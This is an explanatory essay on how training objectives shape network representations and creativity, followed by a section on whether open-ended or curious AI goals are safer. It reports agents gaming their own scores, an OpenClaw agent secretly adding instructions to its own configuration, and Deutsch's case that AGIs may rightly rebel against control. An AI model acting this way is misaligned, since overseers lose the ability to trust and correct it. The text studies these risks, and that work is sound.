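Before retraining, all three networks give the right answer for every input, so any loss that depends only on their answers is the same for all of them. Suppose someone then retrains them to double their output, using only positive values of x. Training raises k, a and c from 1 to 2, but b and d don't change because they have no effect when x is positive. The first network now doubles its output for negative numbers too, since it uses one weight for both sides. The second network's output for negative numbers stays the same. In the third, the change that doubles the output for positive numbers makes it 0 for all negative numbers.

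*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides terms for these three networks. A network's representation is the way its neurons and weights encode what it has learned. The first network's representation is unified, because it holds the rule once and uses it everywhere. The second is fractured, because it holds the same rule in two unconnected pieces. The third is entangled, because changing one behaviour disturbs another that should be independent. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two representations can produce the same outputs and still differ when we intervene on them.

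The unified network isn't always the best. If the positive numbers were profits and the negative ones losses, a designer who wanted to change the rule for profits alone would prefer the second network. Lehman and Stanley accept that several equally orderly representations can fit the same data, and that the best one may depend on what the experimenter wants, which the loss contains no information about.

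### How visitors to Picbreeder found a skull

Much of the evidence about orderly and disorderly networks comes from Picbreeder, a picture-breeding website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. A visitor saw 15 pictures, picked one or more favourites and received a new set of mutated offspring. Visitors could also publish a picture for others to continue breeding. The site as a whole had no goal, although some visitors arrived with one. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a record of 9,758 published pictures and their ancestors.

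Each picture comes from its own small neural network. The network takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the brightness or colour there. Running it for every point draws the picture. Some neurons compute functions that tend to produce regular patterns, such as a bell curve, which is symmetric, or a sine wave, which repeats. NEAT, the algorithm from the maze experiments, evolved the networks.

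The site's best-known picture, a skull, took 74 generations to breed. Woolley and Stanley (2011) report in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* that its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and that people picked these pictures because they liked them. Left-right symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, so later visitors were already breeding symmetrical pictures.

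### Breeding the same pictures on purpose

Woolley and Stanley tested what would happen if the skull became a target. They ran NEAT again with Picbreeder's own mutation code, but replaced the visitors' choices with a fitness score for resemblance to a target picture. They did 20 runs for each of six pictures that visitors had already bred. Each run had 150 candidates per generation, instead of Picbreeder's 15, and could last up to 30,000 generations.

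| Target | Successful runs | Generations: visitors | Generations: new search | Connections: visitors | Connections: new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 of 20 | 1 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 12 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | 5 | none succeeded | 12 | none succeeded |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | 90 | none succeeded | 75 | none succeeded |
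| Skull | 0 of 20 | 74 | none succeeded | 57 | none succeeded |

(The figures for the new search are averages over the successful runs.)

The same kind of network had drawn these pictures before, so the failures weren't due to an inability to draw them. Woolley and Stanley blame deception. The early ancestors of the eye looked nothing like an eye, so a more accurate measure of resemblance would have penalised them even more. They also checked that the score could guide a search. When they supplied the right wiring for the simplest picture and left only its five weights to evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, in an average of 353 generations.

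For the two easiest pictures, the new networks drew much the same image as the originals but needed three to five times as many connections. Woolley and Stanley think a search for resemblance rewards fixes that each make one part of the picture slightly more accurate, whereas visitors could reward a change to the whole design.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. NEAT adds neurons and connections as it runs, so a search lasting thousands of generations has many more chances to build a large network than one lasting a dozen. To separate the two causes, one could run NEAT for equally long with no target and compare the network sizes.

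The comparison also favours Picbreeder because Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after visitors had found them. Visitors only had to find something they liked, while the new search had to find one particular picture. Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. They take this as a reason to stop judging evolutionary algorithms by whether they can hit a chosen target. This difficulty also makes the failures weaker evidence that a target damages a search, because they show how hard it is to repeat a lucky discovery.

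### The same skull from gradient descent

Researchers today usually train networks with gradient descent, which lowers a loss through small changes to the weights, rather than with evolution. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to copy the skull. It got stuck on the skull network's irregular wiring, so they rebuilt the network in ordinary layers that performed exactly the same computation. They then gave this layered network new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every point.

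The copy's output looked identical to the original's, but its internal structure was very different. Kumar and colleagues could check this by drawing each neuron's activity as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the copy, most neurons show irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only in the final output.

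Kumar and colleagues tested whether this matters with weight sweeps, which raise and lower one weight in steps, keep the others fixed, and redraw the picture each time. In the Picbreeder skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In a Picbreeder apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the network that copied the skull, sweeps produced meaningless distortions that usually broke the symmetry. The researchers chose sweeps that showed both networks at their best, and published all the others so that readers could check the choice.

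They also considered whether the copy might have an order that is not visible in single neurons. For example, three strong but overlapping patterns could be spread over a hundred neurons. A statistical method for finding such combinations made the copy look only slightly better organised. When they changed many weights at once in random directions, the Picbreeder skull still varied sensibly and the copy still lost its structure. Networks built from more conventional neurons had the same problem.

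From this they propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis: networks trained towards a specific objective tend to split single concepts into disconnected pieces and mix up unrelated ones. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They compare the first to spaghetti code and the second to well-organised software.

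The evidence for the hypothesis is limited. The networks are tiny, the paper examines only three pictures in detail, and the comparison changes several things at once. Besides having no target, Picbreeder used NEAT instead of gradient descent, grew its networks from small ones, and relied on human taste, which tends to favour symmetry. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that every use of gradient descent leads to disorder.

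The Picbreeder networks may be orderly because the selection process indirectly rewarded order, rather than because it had no target. A picture's line continued only if people liked its mutated offspring, and a mutation is a change of weights. Visitors were thus unintentionally selecting for networks in which small weight changes produce appealing pictures, which is almost the same property that a weight sweep measures. The loss used in gradient descent did not reward this property, because it depended only on the finished skull. A designer could perhaps reward order directly.

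### Changing one ingredient at a time

Later experiments help to separate these causes. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the target and the gradient-descent training but varied the architecture. When they preserved the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network and retrained most of its weights, some neurons became symmetrical, though only with the right settings. They also removed neurons that closely duplicated others, retraining the network after each round. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made the remaining neurons more orderly. Other ways of cutting networks to the same size did not produce this order.

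The number of layers in the network also mattered. Do and colleagues scored each network by changing its weights one at a time and using a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. The score peaked at a particular number of layers, which differed between pictures, and fell when they added or removed a few. The measure is imperfect, since a weight that hardly affects the picture also passes the test. But the target stayed the same when the number of layers changed, so it can't explain the differences in score.

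Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the objective instead. Stanley and Lehman are among the paper's authors. Alongside the main network, they train a small second network, called a unified factored organizer, to compress and rebuild the main network's internal activity. The main network then lowers

total loss = task loss + λ × rebuilding error

where λ sets how much the second term counts. Irregular activity is hard to compress, so this puts pressure on the main network to become more regular. To stop the organizer from simply adapting to the irregular parts, the researchers update it only on the activity it already rebuilds best.

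With this addition, gradient descent could draw the butterfly using noticeably more symmetrical neurons, though not every run worked and the butterfly's body was slightly less accurate. The result weakens the idea that orderly networks require a search without a target. Sheppard and colleagues had a target throughout, and added a second objective for what the first left unspecified. Somebody still had to decide that "orderly" means "easy for a small network to compress". That definition is close to Schmidhuber's view of beauty, but Kumar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it is complete, since the shortest description of a skull might have no separate control for opening its mouth.

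Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of human visitors and gave the models no target. The models' pictures were less varied and less striking than the human ones. People had reached a car by way of a face, an eye and a frog, while the models reached a similar car by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. On one measure of visual variety, the basic version scored 0.614, compared with 0.612 for choosing at random. Giving the models 1,000 different personalities raised the score to 0.665. Earle and colleagues didn't set out to reproduce the orderly internals of the original networks, so we can't tell from their experiment whether human taste caused them. But the experiment does show that removing the target isn't enough to get the results people got from Picbreeder.

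Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, use the skull to argue more broadly that creative work depends on understanding how the ideas it uses developed, and on respecting the constraints that come with them. Visitors who bred from a symmetrical ancestor accepted symmetry as a constraint, and it made later discoveries possible. A forger, by contrast, might copy the *Mona Lisa* perfectly and be hopeless at painting a new portrait. They don't think creativity needs a plan. Percy Spencer invented the microwave oven after a chocolate bar accidentally melted near some radar equipment, but he understood enough to see what it meant.

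The essay is less convincing about present-day AI. It calls the output of language models derivative and says that asking AI systems to generate good solutions from scratch leads to "mediocrity". Claude's solution of the invariant subspace problem later in 2026 is hard to call derivative or mediocre. Budd and Scarfe could reply that proof checkers supply external constraints, which they accept can make an AI system more creative, but Claude still had to come up with the construction.

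### Do tangled internals matter?

A network that gives the right answers may be good enough for many purposes, even if it is untidy inside. Whether this untidiness matters depends on how well the network can later learn something else or handle cases it hasn't seen.

Lehman and Stanley tested the first of these. Networks often lose old knowledge when they learn something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Lehman and Stanley suspected that disorderly internals cause much of it, whereas most researchers treat it as a fault in the training method and try to fix it with special techniques. They repeatedly retrained networks on one part of a pattern, first towards a variation and then back to the original, and checked whether the rest of the pattern survived. The networks with orderly internals forgot substantially less, on both simple functions and pictures. Training new networks to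 imitate the orderly internals also reduced forgetting, which is good evidence that the internals themselves make the difference rather than some other feature of Picbreeder.

An orderly network has this benefit only if the new pattern suits the way the network is organised and the change isn't too large. Even a network built to be symmetrical loses its symmetry if the new slope is too far from the old one.

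To test unseen cases, Sheppard and colleagues used division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. In this system 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The researchers trained a small language-model-style network on half of the 9,312 possible problems. It typically learns the training half quickly but fails on the other half for a long time before suddenly improving, which is called grokking. In one run without the organizer, the network reached 99% accuracy on the training problems in under 1,000 steps, but took about 79,000 to do as well on the others. For most of that time, its answers to the training problems gave almost no sign of whether it had learned division or memorised a table.

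With weight decay, a common method that keeps weights small, the median time to master the unseen problems was 98,000 steps. Adding the best version of the organizer cut it to 8,000. Without weight decay, the time fell from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of the eight runs did not succeed within the limit. Some versions helped even when the organizer's weights were random and fixed, so part of the benefit may come from limiting the network's complexity rather than from a learned model of good organisation. The researchers tuned the settings by trial and error, and the problems are very small.

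Evidence from large language models is mixed. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, as though it had separate procedures for counting different things. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. It may have learned a single procedure for adding, or enough separate ones to cover the usual cases, and we can't tell which from correct answers alone. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that GPT-5 follows instructions 18.3% less well after changes to a prompt that don't affect its meaning. They also cite work that found regular internal patterns for counting, colours and days of the week. They suggest that models may be orderly on subjects with plenty of training data and disorderly where data is scarce.

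*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) looks more directly inside models, including the larger OLMo-2, with 7 billion weights, to test whether they encode a fact once or separately for each kind of question. The method targets a model's use of a fact in one kind of question, such as multiple choice, and measures how much this disturbs its use of facts in other kinds. For facts about countries' languages, the average entanglement scores were 0.15 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no disturbance. These low scores suggest that the models keep much of their knowledge in separate pieces. In Kumar and colleagues' terms, this would be fracture with little entanglement, so the two problems need not occur together.

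Kumar and colleagues expect disorder to do the most harm at the frontiers of knowledge, where data is scarcest. In 2026, trained language models solved problems at the frontier of mathematics, which is evidence against a strong version of this claim. A weaker version could still be true, because more orderly models might have needed less data or computation to reach the same results. Nobody has trained a large model in both ways to find out.

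### Tasks that need a leap

If a loss only partly determines what a network learns, two losses that allow the same perfect answer can still lead to different results in practice. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this for next-token prediction, using small tasks designed to require some creativity.

Two of their four tasks imitate Boden's combinational creativity, which they illustrate with a pun: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The joke connects two unrelated ideas, and its writer has to think of the connection before writing the first line. In the simpler task, a hidden graph links each parent to several children. The model sees examples that list two children and then their parent, and has to produce new trios. The parent is like the punchline, because it comes last but determines which children belong together. In the other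 task, the model has to produce triangles, which are sets of three points all linked to each other. The remaining two tasks imitate exploratory creativity. The model has to list, in scrambled order, links that fit together into a circle or a line.

Such simple tasks allow an exact score:

algorithmic creativity = (different outputs that are valid and not in the training data) / (all outputs)

Suppose a model produces 1,000 trios, of which 300 break the rules and 400 copy training examples. If the remaining 300 include 100 repeats, the score is 200/1,000, or 0.2. This score measures novelty and correctness, and Nagarajan and colleagues don't claim it captures what people value in a joke.

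"Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap" compares next-token training with methods that train a model to predict several tokens together. One of these methods, teacherless training, makes the model predict the whole answer without seeing the correct earlier tokens. On a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, teacherless training scored higher for creativity on all four tasks and led to less copying from the training data. Diffusion models, which refine a whole sequence at once, also did better than next-token training.

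The next-token loss doesn't rule out a perfect solution. The probability of a trio is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given both. A model that got each of these exactly right would generate every valid trio equally often. But these probabilities are hard to learn from limited examples. Once the model is given two children, finding their parent is easy, so it gets little practice at choosing a parent in advance. Nagarajan and colleagues describe their result as inefficient use of data, unlike earlier work in which next-token learning failed almost completely.

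They also found a remedy that keeps the next-token loss. They put a random string in front of each training example, and a new random string in front of each request. The model then gave varied, original answers even when it always picked the most likely next token. This worked about as well as the usual method of adding randomness when choosing each token, and sometimes better. They conjecture that the string lets the model settle on one idea before it starts writing.

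These experiments are quite different from real creative work, and a disadvantage on small graphs may not persist in models that have far more data and can reason at length before answering. But they show that the form of the loss, the amount of data and the source of randomness can all affect how original a model is, even when the task is the same.

### New pictures from a missed optimum

Image generators are creative because their networks fail to minimise their loss. Most are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures and the network learns to guess the originals. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time.

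The loss is usually squared error, so the best guess is an average of all the training pictures, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the noisy one. As the noise shrinks, nearly all the weight moves to a single picture, so a network that minimised the loss exactly would end up reproducing its training data. In 2024, Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University asked why real diffusion models make new pictures instead.

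They argue that common architectures prevent the network from reaching this optimum. In a convolutional network, each part of the output depends mainly on a small patch of the input, and the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears. For example, a training set might contain just two pictures of two pixels each, one all white (1, 1) and the other all black (−1, −1). If the noisy picture is (0.3, −0.1) and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the white picture is about 22,000 times more likely than the black one, so a network that uses both pixels restores the white picture. A network that uses only one pixel at a time makes the first white and the second black, which produces a picture that wasn't in the training data.

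With more pixels and larger, overlapping patches, neighbouring areas have to fit together, so the results look more natural. Kamb and Ganguli described the process as a mosaic of patches from different training pictures. They calculated what an ideal network with these two restrictions would draw, and their predictions closely matched individual pictures from simple trained networks. The match was weaker for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. The theory also helps explain why image generators sometimes draw people with too many limbs, since each limb can look right locally even when the whole body doesn't.

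The optimum in this argument is for the loss as engineers compute it, on a finite set of pictures. A network powerful enough to minimise that loss perfectly would only reproduce those pictures. Engineers want a program that makes good pictures nobody has seen, but the formula doesn't include that goal. The architecture happens to make up for part of what the formula leaves out.

Objectives that reward novelty also don't fully determine what a network learns. The novelty score depends only on what a robot does, so an orderly network and a tangled one that behave identically get the same score. Compression progress comes closer to measuring internal structure because it includes the length of the model, but a short model isn't necessarily easy to extend. In the walking experiment, novelty search evolved simpler networks than fitness search, but it used NEAT, which starts with small networks.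 The same score might well produce tangled networks with another algorithm. Replacing a task with a reward for creativity changes the direction of training, but what the network learns still depends partly on the data, the architecture and the order of discoveries.

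## Would an open-ended goal make an AI system safer?

Choosing a good objective isn't enough to make an AI system safe, because the objective determines only part of what a network learns, but the choice may still matter a great deal. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) recall the standard example of a dangerous objective, an imaginary superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which turns the whole planet into them. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent's capability and its goals are independent, so the machine could understand that its goal is trivial and still pursue it. If the danger lies in pursuing one narrow goal without limit, a machine that chooses its own goals, or that aims only to understand things, might be safer.

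### Raising a mind instead of training it

Deutsch thinks trying to control a thinking machine is itself dangerous. In his view, an AGI would be a person, and creating one would be "much more akin to raising a child" than to ordinary programming. Constant external rewards and punishments would be "poison" to its creativity. He believes an AGI forced into a single purpose would be morally entitled to rebel, as a slave is, and that sooner or later some would. He would therefore give AGIs full human rights and membership in the same culture as humans.

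He still expects some AGIs to be criminals, and thinks society could deal with them much as it deals with human criminals. A court could fine an AGI, for example, which would reduce its access to hardware. The AGI might try to escape punishment by copying itself, but it would have to share its possessions with the copy, including the computers they both run on.

The comparison with children is the weakest part of this argument. A child is born with the human brain's capacities for attachment, sympathy and shame. Deutsch sees no reason to suppose that an AGI raised in a decent society would generally become its enemy, but he gives little reason to expect that a mind without those capacities would not. If the orthogonality thesis is true, such a mind could understand everything the people around it value without caring about any of it.

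A defender could answer that people aren't stuck with the values they start with. They criticise moral ideas much as they criticise scientific ones, and many societies have given up slavery and the burning of heretics. A mind that was better at finding explanations might also be better at finding moral mistakes, if nobody had stopped it from questioning its goals. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that this depends partly on whether moral realism, the view that some ethical rules are objectively true, is correct. If it is, reasoning agents are more likely to reach the same moral judgements as people. But philosophers dispute moral realism, and a machine that knew the moral truth would still need a motive to act on it.

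Deutsch also doubts that a single-minded machine would be as formidable as the paperclip example suggests. He thinks restricting creativity to one goal makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, as he believes happened in prehistoric societies that suppressed new ideas. The mathematical results of 2026 count against this, since the systems that produced them were trained towards objectives people chose.

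He answers the worry that AGIs would outthink us by saying that the same technology will speed up human thought. Even if it eventually does, it matters whether machines get faster first. Machines that thought a thousand times faster than people for one year could each do a thousand years of human thinking before people caught up.

The proposal applies only to machines that are people. Deutsch says that directing a present-day AI more narrowly doesn't harm it, so his view is no reason to loosen the controls on current systems. It also offers little guidance on a machine that keeps producing surprising inventions without being a person.

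### The plan for a maximally curious AI

Elon Musk proposed a different open-ended goal when he launched his AI company, xAI, in July 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted to build an AGI "with the overarching purpose of just trying to understand the universe". Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes his reasons. He thought a "maximally curious" AI would be pro-humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI with a programmed morality could flip to the opposite morality.

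Musk's later statements emphasise truth and human values more than curiosity. In the remarks in PolitiQuote's *The goal with XAI is to have a maximally truth seeking AI*, he still wants to understand the universe but no longer describes the AI as curious. In August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026), he told SpaceX employees that the AI model Grok would learn from their work and called them its "parents". The report describes this as part of a push for human-aligned AI. If Grok is supposed to absorb its values from these employees, Musk has given one answer to the question of whose morality to use.

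An AI could answer every question honestly without wanting to investigate anything, so seeking truth differs from being curious. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* distinguishes between valuing truth as a means to something else and valuing it for its own sake. The safety of an AI that values truth as a means depends on what it wants the truth for. An AI that values truth for its own sake cares about people only as subjects of study or sources of information.

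### What a curious AI might do with people

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, likes the idea of an AI that wants to understand the universe but thinks making this the whole plan would be disastrous. He objects that many scientists find fruit flies interesting, but their interest does little to benefit the flies.

Musk's comparison with Mars shows at most that a curious AI would prefer people to bare rock. But the AI would also compare leaving people alone with everything else it could do to them. If it gave a lifeless planet an interest score of 1, people living in peace 10, and people undergoing experiments 12, it would choose the experiments.

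The scores would also change as the AI learned. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of very happy rats, found out what happened, and went back to less pleasant experiments. An AI that earned its reward from compression progress would likewise gain less from a flourishing society after it had learned the main patterns. It might also choose simulations that need few resources over real people. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that happy, healthy, free humans would be an inefficient way of producing truths for an AI that values truth above all else.

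The best defence of Musk's view is that people, unlike a colony of rats, keep inventing things, so they could remain a source of surprises indefinitely. A patient learner would then have a reason not to destroy something it could never replace. Simulations might not be an easy substitute for real people. If Deutsch is right that nobody can work out what a creative mind will think without running it, an accurate simulation of people would have to contain people. This is a serious reply to the prediction that a curious AI would kill everyone, but it gives less reason to think the AI would treat us well. People also do surprising things in wars and famines, and an AI could learn a lot by keeping different societies in different conditions.

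Alexander also doubts that anyone could instil the right kind of curiosity. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. An AI that uncovered Mayan cities and sent probes to Neptune's moons might seem admirably curious, but its actual goal might be complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. It would then have a reason to empty the solar system, because empty space is easy to know completely. He also imagines an AI that replaces people with random noise because noise is more complex. Compression progress would not reward this, but it would reward the machine that encrypts data and then reveals the key.

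Alexander's most practical objection to Musk's plan for a maximally curious AI is that it is hard to reverse. The owner of an AI that follows orders can order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it starts vivisecting people, but the owner of a maximally curious AI has no such control. Musk could reply that obedient AI gives enormous power to whoever gives the orders. Alexander appreciates that worry, and also fears that programming today's values into AI could prevent moral progress. But he points out that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal, and couldn't change it later.

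### Creativity and control

Ecoffet and colleagues describe a more general problem with steering open-ended systems. The designer has an ideal objective, which is everything they want, including safety. The search has explicit incentives, which are the things it rewards, and the agents it produces may develop incentives of their own. In ordinary training, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal, such as rewarding accuracy to get an accurate classifier. In open-ended search, it is closer to a guess about which conditions will lead to something good, so the designer's job is more like regulating an economy than designing a product.

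Evolution shows how much an ideal objective, the incentives actually used and the resulting agents' desires can differ. We can imagine that evolution's ideal objective was to create beneficial intelligence, but it rewarded only survival and reproduction, and the humans it produced have desires of their own and use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth, including justice and love, depends on people having gone beyond evolution's incentives. A society that ruthlessly maximised reproduction would eliminate these things as inefficient. It might therefore be desirable for AI agents to go beyond their incentives too.

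This is a strong argument against assuming that every such departure is a failure. But when we approve of how evolution turned out, we are judging by human standards. A designer who wanted as many offspring as possible would consider birth control a disaster, and people who build AI are in the designer's position. Human desires have also led to obesity and drug addiction, which few people consider good.

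Open-ended search is useful because it can find things people didn't predict. This also makes it hard to constrain, since they can't list in advance everything it should avoid. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop a technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share all their findings, which helps discovery but can also spread knowledge of weapons. In the other, a central agency controls what scientists work on and what they can tell each other, which probably slows progress.

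Attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and they bred tame foxes within 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to killer bees, and the cane toads released in Australia damaged ecosystems without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

An AI system can have reliable constraints even if its results are unpredictable. Few people can predict a strong chess program's next move, but it will be legal because the program considers only legal moves. Similarly, engineers can disconnect a computer from the internet without knowing what its programs will invent. A rule against harmful ideas is much harder to enforce, because a program can't check an idea for harm as easily as it can check whether a chess move is legal.

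### Proposals for safer open-ended systems

Hughes and colleagues call open-ended systems "increasingly unpredictable by design", but they think safety and open-endedness both depend partly on people understanding what a system invents. If its inventions become too complex to understand, people can't supervise it properly. They also can't learn from it, so it is no longer open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues recommend designing systems that explain their discoveries and draw attention to unexpected, important ones.

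This gives designers who want open-endedness a reason to care about human understanding, but it offers little protection by itself. A system that no longer meets the definition can keep running, and people can understand an invention and still use it to do harm. Hughes and colleagues also want governments to be ready to adapt quickly, and safety measures to be "anti-fragile", meaning they get stronger in response to new risks. This is sensible when some failures are unpredictable, but it works only for failures that people notice and survive.

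Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, originally titled *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, argue that no single test can show that a continually changing system is safe. They define the estimated risk of a future product A as

R(A) = E[h(A) | M]

where h(A) is the harm it would do, M is an observer's current model of the system, and E means the expected value. A product is acceptable if its risk is below a chosen limit. One product may pass while a later one exceeds the limit, so approval of the first doesn't carry over. In practice the danger is greater than the formula suggests, because an observer who has never seen anything like the later product may also underestimate its risk.

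One proposal is continuous supervision, in which automatic monitors that use little compute check everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable supervisors. The supervisors might evolve alongside the system. Designers could also limit how much complexity increases from one product to the next, or keep the search close to behaviour they know to be safe.

The last proposal depends on how designers measure closeness. If each behaviour may differ by up to 0.1 units from the previously approved one, the system can be 10 units from its starting point after 100 approvals. Measuring from the original safe behaviours would prevent this drift, but the search would eventually run out of substantially new behaviours.

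Sheth and colleagues also claim, without proving it, that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI agent whose registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that security fell behind, but better checks might have improved safety without making the skills less novel. In an incident closer to the problem they describe, an OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

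They accept that open-ended search can also help with safety, for instance by finding many different ways to attack a model so that its developers can fix the weaknesses. In that case people have given the search a direction and can keep it in a controlled setting.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

Self-modifying programs offer some early evidence. Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

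The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and a program that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent reads records of its own performance, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

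After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50% on one benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another. Two ancestors of the best agent on the first benchmark scored worse than their parents, which fits Lehman and Stanley's argument about stepping stones. A version of the system without an archive, which always modified the latest working agent, did worse.

The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. In a side experiment, the system gamed one of its own measures, so open-ended exploration doesn't protect against a badly specified score. Zhang and colleagues think similar systems could improve their own safety and transparency if the tests measured those qualities, which means somebody would have to specify them.

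Later systems have opened more of the process to change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors, including one that selects agents by how productive their whole family line is. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let agents rewrite the procedure that creates new agents. While working on paper reviews and robot rewards, these agents developed ways to track their performance and remember what they had learned. The researchers then moved the agents to a new problem, grading mathematics. In 50 rounds the median score rose from 0 to 0.63, whereas the original procedure left it at 0. Moving only the improved procedure gave almost the same result, 0.62, so the agents had learned something general about how to improve.

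The agents write their notes in readable English, which helps people check what the agents are doing. One note records that a change had made a paper reviewer accept 94% of papers. But Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could evolve faster than people can audit them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that keeping the improvement process from degenerating becomes a challenge as these methods become more open-ended.

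In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, the agents couldn't change how the system selected or evaluated them. The researchers kept these parts fixed for stability and safety, although they have begun to experiment with letting agents improve the selection step. These systems are poor evidence that open-ended goals are safe, because the researchers relied on fixed objectives to keep them under control.

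### The wrong direction or no direction

Fixed tasks and open-ended goals tend to fail in different ways. Suppose a laboratory wants new antibiotics and rewards a program for finding chemicals that kill bacteria in a dish. The program might suggest bleach. Its chemists know what they wanted, so they can see the mistake and add a test for harm to human cells.

If the laboratory instead rewards the program for finding new and interesting molecules, the program might find antibiotics, dyes and nerve agents. A nerve agent wouldn't count as a mistake under that reward, because nobody has said which kinds of discovery are good. The chemists can still reject it, but they have to recognise the danger in each result, preferably before anyone makes the chemical.

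An open-ended goal has one advantage. A novelty score falls as an outcome becomes more common, so a machine that sought novelty would have no reason to fill the world with paperclips. But for the same reason, it would have no lasting incentive to leave a good situation alone.

Musk's curious AI could fail in both ways. Its formula for curiosity might not capture what people find interesting, and even a perfect formula would leave out whether people are happy. A mind that chose its own goals, as Deutsch wants, could abandon a bad formula, but its makers would know even less about what it would eventually do.

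### Testing the hopeful claims

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest experiments that would show how far people can control an open-ended search. Researchers could run a search for a while, make several copies, and continue each with different random choices. If the copies invented different things but stayed equally safe, creativity and control would be more compatible than critics fear. Another experiment would test whether novelty search can find many behaviours without ever trying one that makes a robot crash into a wall. In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, robots could hit the walls freely, so those experiments didn't test whether the method can explore safely.

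To test Musk's claim, researchers could put curious agents in a simulated world with simpler creatures and give the agents no reward for the creatures' welfare. The agents could learn about the creatures by watching them or by taking them apart. If the agents kept the creatures alive and well even as the agents became more capable, that would be evidence for Musk's claim. If they did so only while they were too weak to do anything else, that would support Alexander's view. We can learn little from the good behaviour of today's small curious agents, because they have few opportunities to do harm.

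Deutsch's claim is harder to test, because he doesn't think anyone has built a machine that is a person. The best test would be to raise several such minds, with different origins, in freedom and see whether they kept their promises when nobody could punish them. A comparison group raised under strict control would strengthen the evidence, but creating one would be immoral by his own principles. Even the experiment he could accept would require creating the minds first, and a bad result might be impossible to undo.
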